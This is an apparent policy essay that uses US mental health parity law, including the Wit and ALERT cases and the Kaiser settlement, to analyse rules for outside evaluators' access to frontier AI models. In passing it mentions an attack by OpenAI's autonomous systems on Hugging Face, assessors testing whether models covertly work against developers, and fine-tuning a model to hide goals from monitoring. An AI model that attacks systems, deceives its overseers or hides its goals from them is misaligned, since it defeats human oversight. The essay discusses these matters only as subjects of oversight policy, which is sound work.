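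A commenter replying to backslashN thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, SB 53 still covers the models that matter most. Anthropic would also keep its general duties under the law, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But for models below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to produce the reports that SB 53 requires at each release of a frontier model, including those on the role of outside evaluators.

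Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models to stay under the threshold, and it had strong commercial reasons to get more capability from less computing. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That claim also promotes the company, but a company trying to avoid a rule by staying under its threshold would be unlikely to publicize that its models fell below it and ask for a lower one.

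Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every six months, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would make up for about 20 months of progress, after which the rule would miss the same kinds of models again. The 50-employee line in parity law does not become outdated in this way, because Congress wanted to exempt small employers and the number of employees directly measures an employer's size. Compute is only a proxy for what the drafters of an AI law care about, and the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing.

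A developer could also exploit the threshold deliberately by training a very large model, keeping it internal, and using its answers to train a smaller model that it sells. SB 53 does not specify whether the computing used to produce those answers counts toward the smaller model's total. If a capable model fell just below the threshold, a regulator would have trouble telling whether the developer had found a better method or had shifted some of the computing to another model. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's, so a regulator relying on public estimates might have assumed that SB 53 covered models it did not.

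### Defining coverage by capability or function

The obvious fix is to define coverage by what a model can do. Developers already name dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and then test for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A law could cover any model that raises the success rate by more than a set amount, however little computing went into training it.

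A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so it knows early whether a compute-based law will apply. It can measure capability only once the model exists, and a trial with human novices may take months. If an equal-access mandate covers only dangerous models, and the developer uses its own tests to identify them, then a test that misses a danger also leaves outsiders with no right to check the result.

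Some measures of capability are quicker to calculate, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. A law based on loss would be more precise than one based on a list of dangerous skills, but it could cover the wrong models, much as a compute threshold does.

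*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the same tension in a related problem: how to limit the computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would agree on how to apply. They observe that the simplest definition that meets both aims is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to start from a broad category and exclude certain kinds of work. They accept that this definition will sometimes catch harmless activities, because they consider missing a harmful one worse.

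An equal-access mandate could follow that approach by covering every model that employees use for real work unless the developer shows that the model belongs to an exempt group. Developers would then have to give outsiders access to some models that pose little danger. Parity law likewise defines NQTLs by their effect on treatment, which makes them hard to disguise but leaves employers less sure whether they are complying.

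Uncertainty would do less damage if the mandate used a compute threshold to identify companies and a functional definition to identify models. A company would be covered once it had trained any model above the threshold, as under SB 53, and the duty would then apply to every model its staff used for real work, including small ones. Companies would know in advance whether the mandate applied to them, and a more efficient successor model would still be covered. A new company could still build a dangerous model without ever crossing the threshold. The EU's AI Act can cover such a model. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, but also allows the European Commission to designate a model below that line because of its capabilities or reach. A company near the frontier could then be covered without having crossed any line it could have calculated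 beforehand.

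## Gatekeeping: who is let in and at what cost

Gatekeeping here means control over who is let in and how much time, money and paperwork it takes them. It is separate from the standard for judging a request once someone has made it. Even when a rule promises access to patients or researchers, a health plan or an AI developer can use gatekeeping to keep them out without refusing anyone.

### Prior authorization

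Suppose a health plan approves every request for prior authorization, but each request takes a therapist half an hour of unpaid work and the plan a week to decide. Some patients will give up during the week, and some therapists will decide that treating the plan's members isn't worth the extra work. The plan will spend less without refusing any requests, so a regulator who counts refusals won't detect the effect.

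The comparability test would require a plan to explain why it answered requests for physical therapy in a day but took a week to answer requests for psychotherapy. It would not require an explanation from a plan that took a week to answer every request, even though a severely depressed patient may be less able to keep following up than a patient with a bad knee.

According to Bettelheim, plans that broke the parity rules have had to change their limits, reprocess old claims and pay for care they should have covered. These remedies help patients whose claims the plan refused, but not those who gave up before there was a claim, and procedural obstacles tend to make patients give up that early.

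### How a network gets thin

A health plan sets the credentials and paperwork clinicians need to join its network, can stop admitting them when it decides it has enough, and chooses the fees it pays them. Low fees can keep therapists out even if the plan would admit all of them.

Suppose a plan pays therapists $90 a session and other patients pay $150 in cash. A therapist with a waiting list who fills 25 weekly appointments with the plan's members gives up $1,500 a week. Many therapists will therefore leave the network or never join. A member who sees a therapist outside the network owes the full $150. If the plan reimburses 60 percent of the fee it considers fair, and that fee is $90, the member gets back $54 and pays $96, compared with perhaps $30 inside the network. The plan has not turned away the therapist or the patient, and its $30 copayment may still pass the numerical test.

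A plan's network can also look bigger than it is, because its directory may still list clinicians who have retired, moved, left the network or stopped taking new patients. If only one listed therapist in twenty can offer an appointment, a patient will need about twenty calls to find one, and a person in a crisis may give up long before that. Some of the errors are the fault of clinicians who never told the plan they had moved. But the plan has little financial reason to look for mistakes, because each wrong entry makes the network seem larger and a patient who stops calling costs it nothing.

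The Kennedy Forum found a pay gap of 16 to 59 percent in four large networks, which is consistent with this account. The strength of that evidence depends on which services the Forum compared. Differences in training could easily explain why a social worker earns less than a surgeon, but they would be a poor explanation for a psychiatrist earning less than an internist for the same kind of visit. We also can't tell from a pay gap how many more therapists would have joined a network at a higher fee.

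### The Kaiser settlement

In 2026 the Department of Labor settled a suit with Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, which covers about 13 million Kaiser Permanente members, over its provider network. According to Hall Benefits Law's *Kaiser Settles DOL Behavioral Health Parity Suit For $32 Million* (2026), the department found that the network had too few mental health and addiction clinicians, so members paid extra to go elsewhere. The department also alleged that Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires to keep them from getting care.

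Kaiser agreed to pay $28.3 million to members and their providers, plus a $2.8 million penalty. It also promised to monitor its network more closely, shorten waits for appointments and improve its reviews of care. The settlement covers people who were in the plan after January 1, 2021, and paid for out-of-network treatment after trying to get it in the network. People who tried but went without treatment had no bills to reimburse, though they may have been harmed the most.

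Kaiser replied that the suit concerned practices it had ended in 2023. It also pointed to a surge in demand after the COVID-19 pandemic, a shortage of clinicians and a ten-week strike by 2,000 mental health clinicians. Other plans could also cite shortages. Bettelheim cites federal figures that 154 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and notes that many counselors and therapists do not accept insurance. Employers complain that regulators can hold them liable for problems with providers that they do not control.

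The shortage is real and would cause long waits even if every plan were scrupulous. It explains low fees less well, because scarcity usually raises prices. A plan that raised its fees when it ran short of anesthesiologists, but not when it ran short of psychiatrists, would have trouble passing the comparability test. But higher fees would not increase the number of therapists for at least several years. They mostly draw existing therapists away from other plans and from patients who pay cash, so some of what one plan's members gain, other patients lose. The Kaiser settlement does not establish how much of the problem came from the shortage and how much from the plan.

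### How developers choose their evaluators

A therapist outside an insurer's network can still treat patients who pay cash, but an evaluator whom a developer turns away has no other way to test an unreleased model, because access to it is not for sale.

A developer can close a researcher's account even when the model is public. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The companies' terms of service prohibited bypassing a model's safeguards, even to assess threats to national security, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Such terms also deter researchers who never lose an account, because they must decide in advance whether a project is worth the risk.

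Outside evaluators need an invitation to test a model before release. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company wants in an evaluator, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out owning shares in the developer. These criteria are sensible, but the company under examination also decides who meets them, a concern experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

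Security is the best reason for a developer to be choosy about evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model would be a more attractive target.

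*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of third-party access into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after a project ends. Google supported the work, which drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators and elsewhere. The framework matches these dangers with six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to using the developer's computing systems, and assigns the precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. It gives developers reasons to restrict access, but it can also be used to show that a particular restriction is stricter than the danger requires.

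The precautions are burdensome for a small organization. METR checks the backgrounds of the people it hires and trains each of them with mock questioning about confidential matters (METR 2026). It labels its messages and documents using six levels of secrecy, and only staff working on a model's evaluation can see that model's answers. A four-person university group would struggle to copy all these measures, and could fail a developer's security review without anyone judging the quality of its research.

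One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that developers had also considered having their employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Both conditions would make leaks less likely. But few people can do this work, and if a thorough assessment takes six of them, the second condition would mean that four developers need 24 evaluators to run assessments at once.

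It is also unclear who should pay evaluators. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it free access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Insurance is a poor comparison here, because a plan that pays therapists more gets a larger network of therapists who still work for their patients, while a developer that pays more may get a larger group of evaluators who depend on it.

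### Vetted-access programs

Some developers relax some of a model's safeguards for approved outsiders, who must prove who they are and what they do. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* named two such programs for security work, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This is a reasonable compromise because it helps people who defend computer systems without giving the same help to every paying customer.

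These programs cover only the work their designers had in mind. One commenter said security safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another knew of no equivalent program for safeguards on AI research itself, so researchers restricted by those safeguards may have nowhere to apply. A METR employee added that having to work under the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model all the time would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how good AI is at AI research.

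*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what someone in the wrong tier can do about it. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had or how freely they could test the model. This makes it very difficult for even the researchers a developer admits to compare their access fairly with that of its employees.

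### The restrictions on Mythos

The US government became one of the gatekeepers in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in computer defenses. The company gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, but it did not put the model on general sale.

Partners admitted to the program had to keep their findings confidential. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks depended on such partners to learn about flaws in software they shared. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes how Anthropic later changed its confidentiality agreement so that the bank could formally pass on what it found. Secrecy can be prudent while a flaw remains unfixed, but in this case it also limited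 who benefited from the testing.

Anthropic then wanted to give more organizations access, and the White House opposed the plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, the government widened its own access in May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

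In early June, an executive order set up a voluntary preview that would let the government see certain models before any other outside partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, and a week later it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

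RUSI attributes the order to national security concerns and a disagreement over a flaw that might have let adversaries get around the model's safeguards. A government has good reason to worry about such a flaw in a model that can break into computers. But Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and outsiders could not easily tell how much that dispute, rather than the flaw, influenced the decision. The suspension did not last, and later versions of Fable are on public sale.

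An equal-access mandate would have done little in June. It could not have required Anthropic to break an export control order, so British staff of the UK AI Security Institute would have had no right to use either model. The mandate would also have had no benchmark for foreign nationals, because Anthropic's foreign employees were barred too. American evaluators would have had a stronger claim, since the order did not stop American employees from using the models. But a developer that cannot easily check its customers' nationality may suspend access for all of them, as Anthropic did.

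### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with employee-level access.

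Both companies' chief executives endorsed the idea in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". By mid-October, two people familiar with the negotiations had told Reuters that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared it would reveal trade secrets.

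#### Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-member team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team with company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

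The terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

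Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence about what accelerates AI research comes close to showing others how to do it. A person who had dealt with the companies had told Reuters to expect this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk. Still, METR's readers had to take much more on trust in the November report than in the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the earlier report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had provided their most capable internal models, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

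#### OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings). The table combines the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

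| Assessor | Subject | Access | Notable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run at first |
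| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The team can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

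OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask assessors to redact intellectual property and other non-public information or to delay publication. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its supervisors but the released models don't, its public report cannot include the finding. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with the company's staff.

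Similarly, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The rule about employees' statements is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents one employee's mistake from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about itself.

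Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

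### A step toward parity or a two-tier network

Optimists about these arrangements point to how little access outsiders had before. Apollo Research, which had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, now has four months inside OpenAI. No law forced either company to agree. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners on these grounds but insisted that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027. A company that has never had outsiders in its offices may reasonably begin with a few people and a narrow task, because a leak in the first month could end the experiment for everyone.

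On the less hopeful view, the developers have built a narrow network with a preferred provider. At Anthropic, METR's six people are in the top tier of access, other invited evaluators are below them, and everyone else has a customer's account. OpenAI's top tier has less access than Anthropic's, and Transluce said its access there was not comparable to an employee's. The names of four respected assessors may reassure the public, as a long provider directory reassures someone choosing a health plan, but the public can't tell from the names how much the assessors can do, just as the patient can't tell from the directory how much the providers can do. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the limits might leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

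Anthropic's program is closer to parity than OpenAI's, which is better described as a set of well-documented inspections. It is too early to know whether either will grow, but outsiders will find it easier to tell because assessors have the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce's list of declined requests will be public, whereas patients who give up on a provider directory go unrecorded. If later pilots produce shorter lists and admit more organizations, the hopeful view will look right.

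### Possible repairs

Developers could publish the standards for admission, or a law could set them. The standards would state the security precautions for each level of access and the rules on conflicts of interest, and would require developers to give rejected applicants a reason. Hurel and colleagues want the whole industry to use common tiers, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate from scratch with each company. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

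Established evaluators and developers may write standards that only established evaluators can meet. Requirements should therefore rise with the access requested. A small university group that works on the developer's own devices, in the developer's building, doesn't need its own secure computer system. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expected outside access to become easier to provide, because companies will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an employee is a spy, and those controls would also make it less expensive to let in outsiders.

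Deadlines for decisions matter most in short projects. In a six-week assessment, a request made on day 10 and answered two weeks later leaves 18 days to use the access. A rule could give the developer three working days to answer, but it would also have to specify what happens if the developer doesn't. Automatic approval would be fine for extra computing time or an old test report but reckless for a copy of the weights. For sensitive requests, each day of delay could instead extend the assessment by a day. If the law tied a model's release to the assessment, the developer would then have a reason to answer promptly.

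Someone other than the developer could also control admission. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial example. It is independent of the company's management, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so it would not satisfy a critic who distrusts the whole organization. A separate body could choose evaluators and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, similar to the pooled funding Anthropic said it would prefer.

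A government agency would have more authority than either. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Office can demand access under a published statute and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Developers are reluctant to let it in because it also regulates them. The Mythos episode is a reason for caution about the American version, in which officials set a classified threshold and a single letter shut out every foreign user. To limit that power, an independent body could admit evaluators, and the government could object to a particular one on security grounds, in writing and by a deadline.

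None of this would help uninvited researchers who only want to study the public product. Stanford HAI proposed a safe harbor for them, in which developers promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. This would put little burden on developers, although they would need a way to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

A regulator could check any of these repairs by borrowing from the Kaiser settlement, which requires the plan to shorten its waits as well as monitor its network. For AI, the equivalent figures would be the number of organizations that applied for access, the share that got it, and the days between an application and the first working session. The regulator could then question a developer that has excellent written standards but a median wait of five months.

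## Review criteria: how a request is judged

Review criteria are the standards for deciding particular requests from people who already have access. A patient who has found a therapist in the network still needs approval for particular treatments, and the health plan uses medical-necessity criteria to decide whether to pay for them. An evaluator whom a developer has let in also needs approval for particular requests. An equal-access mandate for AI models would need criteria for deciding these, such as when an evaluator asks for a version of a model without guardrails.

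Review criteria can produce unequal results even when everyone goes through the same procedure, and a regulator who checks only the procedure would miss the inequality. Suppose a health plan gives medical and psychiatric patients the same forms, deadlines and appeal rights, and pays for a hospital stay only until the acute symptoms are under control. By then, a patient with pneumonia has usually almost recovered, but a patient with anorexia may be out of immediate danger and still have the underlying illness.

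### The guidelines in *Wit*

The most detailed evidence of how an insurer writes its criteria comes from *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, a class action that began in 2014. United Behavioral Health is part of UnitedHealth Group and also operates under the Optum name. The patients belonged to as many as 3,000 employers' plans. These plans paid only for treatment consistent with generally accepted standards of care, and they let United interpret that phrase.

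United judged requests for care using internal guidelines. One set gave criteria for each level of care, from outpatient visits to residential treatment, in which the patient lives at the facility. A second set dealt mostly with particular diagnoses and drew on the first. Corinna Klein's psychiatrist prescribed therapy two or three times a week. In 2014 United cited its guidelines and limited her coverage to one session a week, and it never answered her psychiatrist's urgent appeal. David Haffner asked for two sessions a week and got one a month, or 12 a year, which is fewer than the 20 visits that many plans allowed before 2008. Parity law's numerical test would have applied if a plan had written such a limit into its terms for everyone. It did not apply here because United imposed the limit through a clinical review of one patient.

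Judge Joseph Spero heard the case without a jury in 2017. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), he concluded that the guidelines were much stricter than accepted professional standards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Remedies Order* (2026) lists eight accepted standards and eight ways in which the guidelines departed from them, including these:

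| Accepted standard | United's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Treat the underlying condition, not only the current symptoms | Put too much weight on crises and acute symptoms |
| Move a patient to less intensive care only if it is likely to be safe and just as effective | Moved the patient if less intensive care was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective |
| When in doubt, choose the more intensive care | Pushed patients toward less intensive care |
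| Provide treatment that maintains functioning or prevents decline | Did not cover treatment to maintain functioning |
| Consider the particular needs of children and adolescents | Did not address them |

Whether the criterion is "safe" or "safe and just as effective" can decide a case. A person with an alcohol addiction might be safe at home with a weekly appointment but much more likely to recover in a residential program.

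### How cost influenced the guidelines

United reviewed its guidelines every year and asked its own clinicians, outside clinicians and professional societies for comments, but it did not specifically ask the clinicians whether the guidelines matched accepted standards. Both of the main organizations that accredit this kind of work approved United's process for developing the guidelines, but they did not assess what the guidelines contained. The committee that approved the guidelines included staff from United's finance and "affordability" departments.

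The American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) publishes criteria for matching patients to levels of addiction treatment. The trial record shows that United considered adopting them in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016. Its own addiction specialists recommended it each time, but the finance department would not agree because it could not estimate the cost. According to the same record, a committee approved broader coverage of applied behavior analysis for autism in 2016, but the chief executive overruled it and told staff to be "more mindful of the business implications."

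United also considered covering transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression that it estimated would cost $9,000 to $14,000 per patient. A committee recommended paying for it only in self-insured plans, where the employer would bear the cost. After a company lawyer advised that United could not make that distinction, a vice president wrote that the company would have to manage the benefit "very tightly."

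A 2014 presentation listed the continued use of concurrent review as United's strategy for "mitigating" parity law's removal of limits on days and visits. This is evidence that United intended reviews to replace those limits, which the studies of authorization rules after 2008 lacked. United was already using concurrent review, so a researcher looking for new restrictions would have missed it. Thalmayer and colleagues, using records from the same company, found that authorization requirements for outpatient visits almost disappeared after parity. Both findings can be true, since a company can require advance permission less often while judging the cases it does review by strict criteria.

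United's witnesses testified that the committee rarely discussed money and that its finance representative rarely attended. Judge Spero was not persuaded, because the other members knew what their decisions would cost. An insurer must consider costs, which its customers ultimately pay. But United presented the guidelines as a statement of accepted clinical practice, so patients and employers could not see that the guidelines were also a way to control spending.

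### What remained after the appeals

The court originally ordered United to reconsider about 67,000 denied claims, with a special master to supervise the company for ten years, according to Mondaq's *Class Achieves Partial Victory in United Mental Health Claims Battle*. United did not have to comply while it appealed. A federal appeals court first reversed the judgment in March 2022. The appeals court held that Judge Spero should have deferred to United's interpretation of the plans, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Landmark Wit Case Addressing Behavioral Health Coverage*.

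The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revised its opinion twice in 2023. In the final version, *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the court rejected the order to reconsider the claims for two main reasons. First, a plan that covers only treatment meeting accepted standards does not promise to cover all such treatment. For example, the plan might also require the least costly alternative. Second, the guidelines contained many provisions that nobody had challenged, and some patients might have lost coverage because of those. However, the court left in place the findings that many provisions were stricter than accepted standards and that financial incentives had influenced them.

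In August 2025, Judge Spero ruled that the patients could still claim that United had been disloyal and careless in writing the guidelines, Wille reported in *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*. His February 2026 order permanently bars United from using the old guidelines to decide whether treatment meets accepted standards. For five years, any criteria United adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards. Patients who lost coverage between 2011 and 2017 get a declaration that United wronged them, but United does not have to reconsider any old claims. According to Law360's *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al*, the patients' lawyers asked in June 2026 for up to $33 million in fees and expenses.

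The patients in *Wit* sued under the federal law on employee benefits, not parity law. Benefits law requires administrators to follow a plan's terms and act in its members' interest. Judge Spero compared the guidelines with professional standards, not with criteria for medical care. His findings therefore do not show that United treated psychiatric patients worse than medical patients, since an insurer could be too strict with both. The patients' rights also depended on the terms of their plans, which an employer could change because benefits law does not require plans to follow accepted standards. For an equal-access mandate, the case is most useful as evidence of what can happen when a company interprets a vague standard that affects its own costs.

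### A review trigger that can work like a visit cap

Regulators did use parity law against United in a separate case about a program called ALERT, short for Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment. UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information* describes ALERT as an "outlier management program" for psychotherapy. The company denied New York's allegations but settled in August 2021.

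ProPublica (2024) used company documents, court records and interviews with former employees to reconstruct how United's program worked. Algorithms searched claims and clinical data and flagged up to 15 percent of patients in outpatient care. Two sessions a week for six weeks, or more than 20 sessions in six months, could trigger a review. A company clinician then phoned the therapist and followed a script to question whether the treatment was necessary. Unresolved cases went to a psychologist, who could end coverage. Regulators alleged that United pushed its callers to either get treatment changed or refer the case to a psychologist in 20 percent of cases, and that the psychologists' reviews usually lasted less than 12 minutes.

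A patient in weekly therapy reaches a twenty-first session after about five months, so the second trigger could apply to an ordinary course of treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients would otherwise continue past 20 sessions. A 20-session cap would cut off all of them. If the plan instead reviews them all and refuses to pay for 200, and therapists stop treating another 150 at 20 sessions to avoid the phone call, the trigger cuts off 350 patients, about a third as many as the cap. The regulator would see only the 200 refusals. To detect the other 150, it could count how many patients stop at each session number and look for a cluster just below the trigger.

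The regulators said United refused to pay for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York, worth $8 million, from 2013 through 2020. United calculated that it saved about $330 per member each time it used the program. ProPublica notes that the regulators did not specifically address in court whether the refusals met medical guidelines. The figures therefore don't show how much of the refused treatment patients needed.

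The parity violation was easier to establish. United reviewed all outpatient psychotherapy but only a few medical and surgical services, according to the New York attorney general's statement as reported in The Hospitalist. The comparability test can therefore stop a review trigger when the difference is this large, but the settlement came about five years after the investigation began and eight years after the earliest refusals in the case.

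Under the settlement, United agreed to pay $13.6 million to patients and about $2.1 million in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M*. The payments also settled a claim that United had paid too little toward out-of-network therapy. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the company did not admit liability but agreed to stop using algorithms such as ALERT to impose extra reviews.

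The agreement covered only plans overseen by New York and federal regulators. ProPublica found that by 2024 Optum was running a similar program, mostly for plans that states regulate. One of its triggers was more than 30 sessions in eight months, a threshold that weekly therapy exceeds. Optum said that the program was separate from ALERT and complied with the law, and that one type of review was voluntary and never led to a refusal. That type would be milder than ALERT, but company documents projected that Optum's "outlier management" strategy would contribute to savings of up to $52 million, so Optum evidently expected some reviews to reduce spending.

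### Judging requests for access to a model

If a mandate gave outsiders access "for safety research" and "where appropriate", a developer, much like United, would be interpreting broad terms while having a stake in the outcome. Suppose an evaluator wants to fine-tune a model to hide its goals, to test whether the developer's monitoring would catch it. The developer might object that the evaluator is creating a deceptive model, or that monitoring has nothing to do with the risk under review.

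A criterion based on purpose would lead to arguments about the evaluator's motives. The mandate could instead require evaluators to name, in each request, a risk and a question the experiment would answer. This would be easier to judge, but it would exclude exploratory work, which often uncovers problems nobody thought to ask about.

Deciding when an evaluator should get a version without safeguards is also difficult. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, which a developer could take to mean whatever is enough to complete a test. The developer could then offer the public version whenever the test can be run on it, even if the test is less likely to find anything that way. This would repeat the flaw in United's rule about less intensive care. A better criterion would let the developer substitute lesser access only if it is about as likely to reveal the problem.

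The standard in *Wit* that clinicians choose the more intensive care when in doubt applies less well to AI evaluation. It makes sense in medicine partly because the main cost of approving too much care is usually money. If a developer wrongly approves access to an unguarded model that can help someone make a biological weapon, people could die. Wrongly refusing access could also lead to deaths if the evaluator would have discovered the danger before release. The mandate could separate the decision to approve a test from the decision about where it runs. A doubtful request could then be approved for the unguarded version, but only on the developer's own computers and under supervision.

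### Safeguards that refuse automatically

Some of the decisions that matter to researchers are made by safety classifiers, without a human reviewer. These automatic filters check the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and block those that seem dangerous. Developers use them mainly because capable models could help people make biological weapons or break into computers. With millions of users, even a tiny proportion of malicious ones could do serious harm.

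When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter will block many harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests but also blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block about 50,000. A developer could reasonably accept this if any of the 99 might have led to an epidemic. But a biosecurity researcher would be wrongly blocked more often than a person asking for recipes, because the researcher uses many of the same words as someone planning an attack.

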